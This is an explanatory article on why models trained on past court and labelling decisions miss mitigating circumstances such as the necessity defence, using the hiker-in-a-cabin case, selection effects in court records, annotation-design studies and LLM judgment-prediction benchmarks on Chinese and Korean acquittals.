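# Common sense and counterfactual reasoning as limits of systems trained on past decisions

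## What does a system trained on past decisions learn, and what does a necessity case ask of it?

Many artificial intelligence systems learn to make or predict decisions from records of past human decisions. These are learned systems, which means engineers fit their behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. Researchers train models to predict a court's verdict from the facts of a case. In bail hearings, many American judges see a computed score for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest. Lenders screen applicants with models fitted to earlier loans. Social media companies train classifiers on posts that human moderators kept or removed. Developers of self-driving cars fit driving software partly to recordings of human drivers.

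Critics often worry that systems trained on past decisions handle ordinary cases well but miss the unusual circumstance that should change the answer. They attribute this to a lack of common sense, meaning everyday knowledge of how things and people work and the ability to apply it unprompted. They also point to difficulty with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different.

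A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a storm and eats the food there can plead necessity, the defence that breaking the rule was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. His *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) describes a backpacker who smashes the window of a boarded-up cabin in a blizzard, stays three days, eats the owner's supplies and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the backpacker plainly justified. An official comment in the *Tennessee Code Annotated* uses a hiker who shelters from a snowstorm in a vacant cabin as an example of someone the courts should not convict of trespass. Yet a short report of a forced window, a stranger inside and missing food would fit a burglar just as well.

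### Learning from a decision record

A decision record is a set of stored cases and the decisions people made in them, used as training data. A court system's files on break-ins are one example. Each case supplies an input, such as a description of the facts, and a label, such as the verdict. Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's verdict, charge or sentence from the facts. In *Beyond Guilt*, a study of Chinese criminal cases, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the input as x and the label as y, where y comes from a fixed set of possible answers. In the earlier work they review, that set held only criminal charges, so a model could not answer "innocent".

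The model starts with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Given an input, it assigns a probability to each possible label. A loss function then scores how far the model was from the recorded label, and training changes the parameters so that the average loss over all cases falls. With N cases, a standard choice is

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where P(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the label that case i actually carries. Zhang and colleagues use a loss of this form to adapt language models to the task. A language model is a learned system trained on large amounts of text to continue it, and usually trained further to follow instructions.

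An invented example shows what this procedure produces. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 1,000 break-in files, because each mentions a forced window and missing food and little else. Courts convicted in 990 of these cases and acquitted in 10. If the model gives "guilty" the probability q in all of them, its average loss is −0.99 log q − 0.01 log(1 − q). This is lowest when 0.99/q = 0.01/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.99. The model therefore does best, by the measure its developers chose, when it reproduces the frequency of convictions. It estimates what courts usually did in similar recorded cases. The formula doesn't include whether the courts were right or why they decided as they did.

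If the model must give one verdict per case, it will choose "guilty" all 1,000 times and be correct in 99% of cases. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to exceptional cases, and two error rates are more useful. The false-guilty rate, the share of innocent cases labeled guilty, is 100% here, and the false-not-guilty rate, the share of guilty cases labeled not guilty, is zero.

The calculation assumed, however, that the model cannot tell the files apart. If the files mention storms, and the record includes enough storm cases that ended in acquittal, the same averaging will move the estimate for storm cases towards acquittal. The hiker's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether anyone wrote the storm down and on how often such cases reached the record.

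The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the training examples came. An out-of-distribution case is of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it, such as a hiker who breaks in to escape a cloud of leaking chlorine when the record contains no gas leaks. The model had almost no training on such cases, so its answer will depend on what it learned from others. Some of what it learned may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being the reason for it. If most of the thieves in the record came by van, the word "van" will raise the predicted chance of guilt, and a hiker may be rated less likely to be guilty just for being on foot. For a language model, a case that is missing from the court files may still be common in the training text, which probably includes survival stories and the cabin case itself, since lawyers tell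 it so often.

Some labels are decisions, such as verdicts, and others record a later outcome. A bail file may hold both the judge's ruling and whether the released defendant later came back to court, and a loan file may hold both the approval and the repayments. A model fitted to rulings estimates what judges do, while a model fitted to court appearances estimates what defendants do, so it can differ from the judges and be right. But outcomes are recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions, such as release on bail, a problem researchers call selective labels. Nobody observes whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned. In the hiker's case, the label can only be somebody's decision, because no later event settles whether a conviction was correct.

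### The elements of necessity

The most discussed statement of the defence is section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a draft statute that a private body of lawyers adopted in 1962 as a model for American states. Conduct is justifiable under it if the person believes the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to himself or someone else, and if that harm is greater than the one the broken law aims to prevent. The defence fails if the law already has a specific provision for the situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to rule the defence out. A person who recklessly or negligently caused or misjudged the emergency also loses the defence against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough. A hiker who ignored a storm warning may therefore lose the defence on some charges where a hiker surprised by the weather might keep it.

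Section 34 of the German Criminal Code applies to a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest. The person must have no other way to avert the danger, the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one sacrificed, and the act must be an adequate means of averting the danger. Tennessee's statute requires a reasonable belief that the act is immediately necessary, and the harm avoided must "clearly" outweigh the harm caused, by ordinary standards of reasonableness. These differences hardly matter for the hiker who would otherwise have died, but they could decide the case of a hiker who burned antique furniture to avoid an uncomfortable night.

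The *Model Penal Code* is more prominent in classrooms than in statute books. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of a necessity defence. A treatise section, *§ 22.02 General Rules*, cites a count of 44 American jurisdictions that recognise some version of it. Both can be true, since courts may recognise a defence that no legislature has enacted. If a model is trained on American judgments, the rule behind the labels will probably vary from state to state.

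Two of these elements cannot be applied from the words of the statute alone. One is the comparison of harms, which the judge or jury makes, not the person who acted, as Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains. The statute does not specify how to compare them, and Teuber's *The Necessity Defense* notes that the principle gives little guidance on what weights to assign or how to strike the balance. In the cabin case, people hardly notice this lack of guidance because they know that a night in a blizzard can kill, that a glazier can replace a window, and that an owner who has boarded up for the winter will not need the beans soon. None of this is law, and a police report would probably leave most of it out.

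Franklin (2012), in *How much of commonsense and legal reasoning is formalizable?*, argued that the obstacles to automating legal reasoning are the same ones that block the automation of common sense, and that they are most evident where law has to draw on ordinary knowledge of the world. He was assessing fifty years of attempts to express such reasoning in logic, so his pessimism does not necessarily apply to systems that learn from text. But his account of what a legal decision draws on does not depend on how a system is built.

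A necessity case also requires a counterfactual judgment. Saying that the hiker had to break in means that something worse would have happened otherwise, because the road was too far, the phone had no signal, and no inhabited house was within reach. Where the statutory test is the person's belief, the question is what the hiker expected to happen without the break-in (and, in Tennessee, whether that expectation was reasonable), but it still concerns events that did not happen. The case file can describe the weather and the map, but not the night the hiker would have spent outside. How far any record of actual decisions can support conclusions about such alternatives is a hard problem in the theory of causation.

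Both demands were hard to meet in the leading English case, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, decided by the England and Wales High Court in 1884. The crew of a wrecked yacht were adrift in an open boat, and two of them killed and ate Richard Parker, a boy already weaker than the rest. On the counterfactual question, the jury found that the men would probably not have survived without feeding on the body, and that the boy was likely to have died before them. The judges responded that a ship might have picked the men up the next day, or no ship might ever have come, and either way the killing would have been useless. On the weighing of harms, Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, asked, "By what measure is the comparative value of lives to be measured?" The court relied mainly on a broader ground, that necessity of this sort does not justify killing an innocent person at all, and it found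 both men guilty of murder.

Other authorities set the limits of necessity differently. *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (Christie, 2006) reports that the official commentary on the *Model Penal Code* suggests the Code's defence can cover killing one innocent person to save several, a view Christie rejects. Authorities have also disagreed about whether taking food, as the hiker did, is a crime. Coleridge relied on Lord Hale, an older authority, who held that a person who secretly stole food out of extreme hunger was a felon under English law. Francis Bacon had written that such a person committed no felony. The same facts can therefore carry different labels in different places and periods, even when everyone recorded them correctly.

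### Justification, excuse and mitigation

A circumstance can help an accused person in several ways. A justification makes the act lawful. An excuse leaves the act wrong but frees the person from blame. Mitigation reduces the penalty but leaves both the wrong and the blame in place. Here, "mitigating context" means any circumstance that reduces or removes blame, or that should soften a decision, whether through justification, excuse or mitigation.

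German law separates justification from excuse in neighbouring sections. Someone who meets the conditions of section 34 does not act unlawfully. Under section 35, someone who acts unlawfully to save himself, a relative or someone close from a danger to life, limb or liberty acts without guilt. Duress in the *Model Penal Code* is a standard example of an excuse. It protects someone who gives in to a threat of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) puts mitigation and a full defence in the same article. Under article 18, a person who commits a criminal act to escape an immediate danger receives a lower penalty if he could reasonably have been expected to give up the endangered interest, and commits no offence if he could not. American law also has an "imperfect" necessity defence, which leads to a shorter sentence or a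 conviction for a lesser offence, according to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning. LegalFly's *Case summary R v Dudley and Stephens 1884* recounts that the court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death and the Crown then commuted their sentences to six months in prison.

According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in Germany, Japan and China ask in a fixed order whether the conduct fits the definition of the offence, whether it was unlawful, and whether the person was culpable. The hiker's conduct may well fit the definition, but the hiker is acquitted at the second question because the conduct was not unlawful. A child below the age of criminal responsibility is acquitted only at the third, for lack of culpability. A data set with a single verdict column would record the two acquittals identically and a heavily mitigated conviction simply as "guilty".

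The hiker may still be liable to the cabin's owner even if the break-in was justified. Feinberg held that the hiker infringed the owner's right but did not violate it. He took this distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who counts an infringement as a violation only when it is also wrong. Under section 3.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a justified act can still give rise to a civil claim. Feinberg and the legal philosopher Jules Coleman think the hiker has to pay for the window, while Christie argues that nobody owes compensation for property destroyed to save a human life. The same break-in could therefore appear as an acquittal in a criminal record and as a judgment against the hiker in a civil one.

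### Exceptions that nobody can list in advance

A legislature cannot write every exception into a rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained that legal rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless some circumstance defeats them, and that no one can list all of those circumstances beforehand. An exception here is a case that the words of a rule cover but to which people should not apply the rule.

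Exceptions differ from borderline cases, which Hart also discussed. In his example, which Franklin takes up, an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and someone arrives on roller skates. It is unclear whether the word "vehicle" covers roller skates. The hiker's case need not involve any such doubt, since the rules on property forbid breaking a stranger's window and eating his food. Franklin observes that the reason for the ban, perhaps the danger to people in the park, often helps more than any measure of how vehicle-like roller skates are. Deciding the hiker's case also requires asking what the rule is for.

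The cases support Hart's view. In 1810 a storm forced an American ship, the *William Gray*, into Antigua during an embargo on trade with the West Indies, and the governor made the captain sell his cargo. The embargo statute had no exception for bad weather, but according to Teuber, the court acquitted the captain on a principle of necessity that it traced back to "time immemorial". The commissioners who drafted a criminal code for England declined to list the situations that would count as necessity. In a passage that the *Dudley and Stephens* judgment quotes, they thought it better to leave such questions until they arose, if they ever did.

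Some philosophers have held that it must be possible in principle to state a right in full, with every exception. Feinberg replied that a full statement of the right to life alone would fill at least a book, that nobody had written it, and that people who agree on the short version would quarrel over the long one.

Section 2.12 of the *Model Penal Code* requires a court to dismiss a prosecution when, given the circumstances, the legislature cannot reasonably have had that kind of conduct in view. According to the explanatory note, the court should make the exception it believes the legislature would have made with the case before it. This is another counterfactual judgment, here about lawmakers. The judge must also file written reasons. A data set that records the dismissal as a label but omits the reasons lacks the information that would be most useful in the next unforeseen case.

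## Why do records of past decisions leave out mitigating circumstances?

Missing reasons are one of several gaps in the records. Mitigating circumstances can be lost before anyone opens a file or while someone is writing it. They can also be in the files but have almost no effect on training. The cause matters because collecting more cases closes only some of these gaps.

### Rare cases and average loss

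Suppose a record holds 100,000 break-in cases, and the courts correctly accepted a necessity defense in 50 of them (these numbers are invented). A model that ignores necessity can get at most those 50 cases wrong as a result, which lowers its accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points.

The necessity cases also have little effect on the average loss. If the model assigns a probability of 1% to "not guilty" in each of the 50, each one adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the total loss, and together they add 0.0023 to the average over all 100,000 cases. Raising the probability of the correct label in the other 99,950 cases from 95% to 96% would lower the average by about 0.0105, which is four and a half times the reduction from getting every necessity case perfectly right. Training will therefore mostly affect how the model handles burglary cases.

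The penalty isn't zero, and a large model may have enough parameters to improve on both. But the 50 necessity cases are probably a mixture of storms, floods, medical emergencies and people running from attackers, so there may be only a few of each kind. The developers may also miss the failure, because a random test set of 2,000 cases would contain one necessity case on average, and more than a third of such test sets would contain none. Real records can be even more lopsided. The public Chinese data sets that Zhang and colleagues started from contained only guilty verdicts.

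### Cases that never reach a court

Police and prosecutors see the hiker's case before any judge does, and they often drop the case if the claim of necessity is strong. This can greatly distort the record. Suppose 1,000 people break into buildings in genuine emergencies. Police and prosecutors let 980 of them go without a trial, and the courts try the other 20 and convict 12.

A record of trials then shows a conviction rate of 60% (12 in 20) for emergency break-ins, although the courts convicted only 1.2% of all 1,000 people. A model fitted to the trials gives a fair estimate for the next case that comes to trial. If a police force used the same model to decide whom to charge, the model would overstate the chance of conviction fiftyfold, because it would also be scoring the people who used to go home without a trial.

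The 20 cases that went to trial are also unrepresentative. Prosecutors presumably tried the cases with doubtful excuses, such as that of the hiker who broke in to avoid an uncomfortable night. A model fitted to these cases may learn that a storm is usually a poor excuse, but the record supports this only for cases prosecutors thought worth trying. Ten times as much data selected the same way would not help, since it would show 120 convictions in 200 trials, the same rate as before.

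Jeong and Lee (2026) make the same point about real criminal courts in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*. A case gets to court only after investigators have found enough suspicion of guilt, so the files start from that suspicion. Published opinions are an even narrower selection, because the vast majority of cases settle or end in some other way without one. This is partly why Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used an experiment instead of published cases to test how language models decide an appeal.

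This gap is related to selective labels, where a case is on file and only its outcome is missing, but here nothing in the record shows that the case existed.

### Facts written up afterwards

The facts in a court file are someone's account, usually written for a purpose. Jeong and Lee describe the fact sections in criminal judgments as prosecutors' narratives, written to justify a finding of guilt, but developers of judgment-prediction systems have generally treated them as neutral summaries. An officer who has decided to charge the hiker has good reason to describe the window and the missing food, and less reason to note the temperature.

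A separate problem is that the facts usually become final only when the judge reaches judgment, as *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out. In a trial, the judge first decides which facts the evidence proves and then applies the law to them. A system trained on these facts therefore needs input that does not yet exist when a defendant or a lawyer would want a prediction.

Hindsight can also make mitigating context look easier to detect than it is. A judge who acquits the hiker has to explain why, and will probably describe the blizzard at length, while one who convicts may mention the weather in half a sentence. A model trained on these judgments can do well by treating a long passage about weather as a sign of acquittal. A new police report has no such passage, so the model will lean towards guilt even if the storm was just as bad.

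Swiss courts also describe the facts in more general and summarised form at each level of appeal, according to *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), which presents a collection of their decisions in several languages. Court clerks estimated that the facts take about 10% of the time spent drafting a decision and the legal reasoning 85%. In criminal cases, though, they put the facts at 45%, so the problem may be milder where necessity is most likely to come up.

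One way to avoid hindsight is to use only documents that the parties filed before the outcome. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) did this for ordinary civil cases in American state and federal courts, where the possible outcomes were a win, a loss or a settlement. The forecasts were correct for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. The most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right 95 to 97% of the time, but the model could make them for only about 5% of documents. These figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that predict a yes-or-no result from finished judgments, but they suggest that prediction is much harder before a court has written its account of the case.

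### What the judge knew and nobody wrote down

A judge may act on information that never enters the record, such as how a witness spoke or what a paramedic said in the corridor. Write x for what the file contains and u for what the judge knew besides. A model that sees only x can at best learn

P(guilty | x) = Σ P(guilty | x, u) · P(u | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of u. This is the average verdict over everyone whose file looks the same, weighted by how common each value of u is among them.

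Suppose 100 files all describe a forced window, missing food and a night in January. In 30 of the cases, the judge learned in court that the accused had hypothermia, and acquitted. In the other 70 there was no such evidence, and the judge convicted 63 times. The model gives each of the 100 people a 63% chance of conviction, which is the correct rate for the whole group. But this is far too high for the people with hypothermia, whom the judge never convicted, and too low for the others, who faced a 90% chance.

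The model can also be wrong about a different group. In a mountain district where 80 of every 100 such intruders have hypothermia, a judge with the same habits would convict only 18 of the 100. The model would still predict a 63% chance of conviction, because nothing in the files has changed.

More files of the same kind would only make the 63% estimate more precise. Adding a column for hypothermia, or a stand-in for it, would help more. If some files mention an ambulance, the model can treat that as a rough sign of hypothermia and separate some of the cases. Published opinions tend to contain few such details because, as Posner and Saran note, they do not include the factual record and usually omit some of the briefs.

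### The "official story" of law

Judges write down reasons for their decisions, but those reasons may not be what moved them. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, bases an argument about AI on this possibility. In the "official story", law consists of clear rules and judges have little discretion in applying them. Legal realism, by contrast, holds that judges also respond to moral, political and practical considerations. Posner and Saran suggest that language models absorb the official story because so much of their training text repeats it. Judicial opinions and many textbooks present decisions as following from rules, while more sceptical accounts by scholars and practitioners make up a small part of the text.

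In an experiment, American judges were more lenient to a defendant whom the case materials portrayed sympathetically, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. A model trained on those reasons would have no record of sympathy's effect. When Posner and Saran told OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it kept the same outcome and defended the rule on moral and practical grounds.

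Other explanations fit as well. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) also consider that developers may have trained their models to respect the rule of law, which would produce the same behaviour whether or not the official story contributed to it. In the earlier paper, they say their conclusion would not cover models that developers have fine-tuned or trained with human feedback. This exemption is puzzling because OpenAI had used human feedback to train the model Posner and Saran tested.

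It also matters what the developers train the model to predict. If they train it to predict verdicts, and the input includes the sympathetic details, the model can learn that those details lower the chance of conviction, whatever reasons the judges gave. Gaps between judges' stated and actual reasons are a problem mainly for models that learn from the text of opinions. Where the law recognises necessity, a judge who acquits the hiker on that ground will normally say so. But where the law offers no suitable defence, a judge who thinks the hiker deserves to go free may instead find that the prosecution failed to prove intent. The record will then attribute the acquittal to a lack of proof of intent, which had little to do with the judge's actual reason.

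Fixing this by making an AI judge fully match human judges would create another problem, because the AI would have to decide partly on unstated grounds and then write an opinion that left them out. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that he called the gap between public justification and actual decision the "paradox of the official story".

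### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Besides using court decisions, developers often pay people to label examples, and the wording of the question can remove leniency from the data before training begins. For example, a developer who wants to detect rule violations might ask people only whether certain features are present, and then have a program apply the rule. This seems more objective than asking people whether the rule was broken, and logically both methods should produce the same labels.

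In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking people which features an item has leads to the same verdicts as asking them whether it breaks a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers had 2,000 images or short texts labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Twenty people labelled each item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if any feature was. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that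 justified their answer.

The descriptive labels were harsher for all four codes. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was largest for items people tended to disagree about. Among the contested meals, 63% received significantly different labels in the two conditions.

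To test whether the labels differed only because people who had read the rule knew more about the situation, the researchers ran a third condition. They told people the context (for example, that the clothes were for an office or school) but still asked only about features. These labels still differed from the normative ones. Neither asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" nor changing the order of the questions made a significant difference.

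Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the normative ones. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and more often misclassified acceptable items as violations. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half the training data. For online comments, using a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while training the smaller model on normative labels instead improved it by 5.5 (a difference that was not statistically significant on every test).

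The researchers think people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone, whereas a wrong answer about sugar is only a wrong description. That seems plausible, though the experiment did not test it directly. The experiment also involved no excuses. The rules were simple, nobody's intentions mattered, and the gap came from close calls about words like "large" and "high". The result shows that a purely factual question can remove some leniency even where there is nothing to excuse, but it does not show how labellers would treat the hiker.

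An earlier set of experiments did involve excuses, though not necessity. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw gave people stories such as one about Doreen, who drives at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because she doesn't know her speedometer is faulty. Only 56% of the participants said that the person in such a story had broken the rules. When a chess player overran a time limit and the story gave no clear excuse, at least 95% said so. When participants in further experiments could answer that the person broke the rules "unintentionally", almost all of them did.

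People asked whether someone broke a rule may therefore answer partly according to whether they blame that person. If a labelling form for the hiker's case had only a yes-or-no box for "violation", some labellers might tick "no" because they excuse him, and others "yes" because he did break the window. Someone reading the labels could not tell whether the labellers disagreed about the hiker or understood the question differently.

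Later work extends the concern to the design of the form. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained a model on the labels from each. The share of posts labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the trained models' predictions. The problem remains when a language model does the labelling. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) warns that such labels can be stable when the researcher repeats the same task but still change under another, equally defensible design. Discarding labels in which the model reports low confidence does not replace trying a second design.

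When language models judge whether a rule was violated, their labels depend on which other rules they are shown. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models label a given rule as violated less often when it appears in a full set of 57 rules than when it appears alone. This could be a form of leniency, or the models may miss more violations when they have more rules to check.

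### What richer text and pretraining can supply

Much of the criticism of decision records is about records kept as tables, with a row for each case and a column for each feature the designers chose to include. A table with no column for weather cannot represent the hiker's storm. A language model reads the whole report, so it can use a passing mention of snow even if no designer planned for it. It also draws on what it learned earlier from general text.

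There is evidence that this helps. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that when language models judge whether someone has broken a rule, their answers follow the rule's purpose as well as its wording. Changing the instructions shifted the answers but did not hide this pattern, which also held for smaller, cheaper models. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o received summaries that probably left out the subtle details about the defendant. Some newer models that could take in the full documents did respond to those details, though not all in the same direction.

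Jeong and Lee had a language model play a defence lawyer who challenges the provisional verdict at each stage. In one comparison, this cut the false-guilty rate from 53% to 11% without any retraining, but it also raised the false-not-guilty rate from 4% to 34%. They describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the line between guilty and not guilty, so part of the improvement seems to come from a general reluctance to convict rather than a better reading of the facts.

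For language models, this does much to solve the problem of rarity. It matters less that a court's files contain only fifty necessity cases if the model's training data includes the idea many times elsewhere. A scoring model that a lender or a court fits to a table learns only from that table, so the argument from rarity still fully applies to it.

The problem of one-sided or late-written facts is smaller for language models, but it remains. Developers can train on documents from before the decision, and a model may have learned to read a prosecutor's account with some suspicion, but it still can't tell whether a particular officer left out a mitigating circumstance such as a storm. It is harder to assess how far judges' official explanations of their decisions mislead a model. General text includes plenty of scholarship and journalism about how judges really decide, but whether training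 gives it enough weight is an open question, and the answer may differ between models.

The reply does little to address filtering before trial or unrecorded information. A language model may well have learned that, in general, prosecutors drop cases with strong claims, but only records from the police and prosecutors who dropped the 980 missing cases would supply those cases and show what they had in common. Unrecorded information becomes available only if someone records it, for instance with a body camera that shows the hiker shivering. Without the footage, no model can tell the 100 identical files apart, and the best estimate they support is still 63%.

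## Do models trained on court judgments recognise necessity and self-defence?

A model may fail to take the storm into account even when the case file describes it. Three linked studies, published between December 2024 and November 2026, tested language models for this failure on criminal cases from China and South Korea. Zhang and colleagues rewrote guilty cases as innocent ones. Jeong and Lee then tested models on real acquittals, and a third team built pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact.

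### Training data without acquittals

Much of the Chinese research starts from *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 2,676,075 criminal cases filtered from 5.7 million documents on a website of the Supreme People's Court. Each case has a description of the facts and three labels: the articles of the criminal code that the court applied, the charge, and the prison term. No label stands for an acquittal. The researchers also removed the first 102 articles of the code because they do not concern particular charges. These include article 20 on self-defence and article 21 on necessity, so neither defence appears in the labels.

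A simple neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained on this collection still named the correct charge in 97.6% of test cases, partly because ten charges make up 79% of the collection. But its recall, the share of cases of a given charge that it found, was only 21.4% when averaged over all charges with equal weight, so it must have missed nearly every case of many rarer charges.

Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are correct:

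F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the earlier example of 1,000 break-in files with 10 acquittals, a model that always answers "guilty" is right 99% of the time but has an F1 of zero for "not guilty". A model that finds 5 of the 10 acquittals and wrongly acquits 20 guilty people has a recall of 0.5, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of about 0.29.

Zhang and colleagues tested language models specialised for law on a mixture of guilty and innocent cases, and even the best scored an F1 below 0.3. One Chinese legal model, DISC-LawLLM, scored 61.07% on the guilty cases and 0% on every kind of innocent case. Its developers had trained it for judgment prediction on data in which nobody was innocent. The 0% reflects that training, so it is little evidence of whether the model could follow an argument from self-defence.

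### Innocent cases made from guilty ones

To create the innocent cases in their benchmark, LJPIV, Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite guilty cases from existing data sets, and people then checked the results. The rewriting followed the three questions that Chinese judges ask in order, about the offence, unlawfulness and culpability. For unlawfulness, the model added facts that amount to self-defence or necessity and left the rest of the story unchanged. The innocent cases are split 3:1:1 across the three questions.

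Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, training them further on these cases, which improved the predictions. Jeong and Lee repeated the fine-tuning with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. On fresh cases from the same source, the model's false-guilty rate was 9.29% and its false-not-guilty rate 27.14%. On a second Chinese collection, rewritten by the same method, the false-guilty rate rose to 47.60%. What the model learned from one set of rewritten cases apparently applied only partly to the other.

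In one of the rewritten cases, a man sees signs that his wife means to kill herself. To keep her from jumping off the building, he chokes her and pins her to the bed until she stops reacting. He then locks the door and leaves, thinking she has fallen asleep. An hour later he finds her struggling to breathe and calls an ambulance, but she dies. Jeong and Lee call the story implausible. The label is doubtful too, because choking someone until she stops reacting hardly seems the only reasonable way to keep her indoors. A model trained on many such cases could learn a shortcut, predicting acquittal when the story contains an emergency that doesn't fit the rest of the story.

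### Real acquittals from South Korea

For comparison, Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. They used only judgments from courts of first instance, which establish the facts, while higher courts mainly interpret the law. They sorted the acquittals by searching the courts' reasoning for keywords, and a police investigator checked the results. In 1,464 cases the court found that the offence itself was not established, in 431 it accepted a justification, and in 226 it found no culpability.

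In one of these cases, a driver and his passenger quarrel, and the driver stops the car. The passenger, who is stronger, kicks the door on his way out and punches the driver in the eye and chest. The driver grapples with him, both fall, and the passenger hits his head and dies some days later. The text doesn't mention self-defence, so the reader has to infer it from who attacked whom and how the injury came about.

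The fine-tuned model found 82.93% of the innocent Korean defendants guilty and acquitted 50.12% of the guilty ones. It therefore convicted innocent defendants at a much higher rate than guilty ones, and reversing every verdict would have made the results more accurate.

Jeong and Lee blame overfitting to artificial signs of innocence. That is a reasonable explanation, but the model was also trained on Chinese texts under Chinese law and tested on Korean texts under Korean law. Before any fine-tuning, the same small model, prompted to work through the three questions, convicted 84.49% of the innocent Korean defendants, compared with 53.21% of the innocent defendants in the rewritten Chinese cases. So most of the failure to acquit existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did clearer harm in the cases of guilty defendants, where it raised the share acquitted from 9.99% to 50.12%. A fairer test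 of synthetic against real innocence would keep the country and language fixed, for example by training on rewritten Korean convictions.

The keyword sorting also deserves some caution. The revised public release of the data, *Natural Innocent*, has 3,200 cases. Acquittals for lack of culpability fell from 226 in the original to 98, while justification cases fell only from 431 to 399.

### A defence lawyer at each stage

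Jeong and Lee added a defence lawyer, which is the same model as the judge with different instructions. The lawyer objects to each of the judge's provisional answers, and the judge then reads the objection and answers again. The first answer in the defendant's favour ends the case. On unlawfulness, the lawyer's instructions mention self-defence and necessity and suggest looking for imminent danger and signs that the act was unavoidable.

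One Korean case shows how the procedure works. A 76-year-old man who had lost money at cards came back to his host's house with a knife, threatened to kill him and wounded him slightly. Someone took the knife away. The host then held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, and called the police twice while he waited. The man died. The model first answered that the danger had ended when the man lost the knife, so the force was excessive. In the role of defence lawyer, it then objected that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the host had held him for so long because he was waiting for the police, who came late. The model then accepted self-defence. Both answers relied on the same facts but differed over what would have happened if the host had let go.

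On the Korean data, the lawyer role cut the small Qwen model's false-guilty rate from 84.49% to 16.69%, but raised the share of guilty people it acquitted from 9.99% to 31.29%. Of the 404 wrongful acquittals under the lawyer role, 370 came at the first question, whether the offence had taken place. In about two thirds of those 370, the model's answer was "no" even though its reasoning concluded that the elements of the offence were met. This is a weak model's error, and Jeong and Lee report that it is much rarer in two commercial models. But the same error would count as a success when the defendant was innocent, so some of the drop in false-guilty verdicts may come from acquittals that the model's own reasoning did not support.

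The lawyer reduced wrongful convictions less with other models, and with one it increased them. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 mini wrongly convicted 59.71% of the innocent Korean defendants without the lawyer and 58.46% with it. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 76.75% to 61.95%. For Meta's small Llama 3.1, it rose from 36.73% to 46.39%, because the model had been acquitting nearly half of the guilty defendants and adding the lawyer made it convict more of both the guilty and the innocent.

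What Jeong and Lee call "guilty bias" in small models is partly an effect of the prompt. When they simply asked Qwen for a verdict on the rewritten Chinese cases, it convicted 29.64% of the guilty defendants and 29.64% of the innocent ones, so its verdicts carried no information about who was guilty. It leaned strongly towards guilt when the prompt first made it list the elements of the crime.

### Is necessity reported apart from self-defence?

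Jeong and Lee break down their Korean results only by the stage of legal analysis at which the court acquitted, so they give no separate figure for necessity. Among the 431 justification cases, the lawyer role cut the small Qwen model's false-guilty rate from 86.31% to 17.40%. The drop was almost the same for acquittals where the offence was not established (from 85.79% to 17.08%) and similar for those where the defendant was not culpable (from 72.57% to 12.83%).

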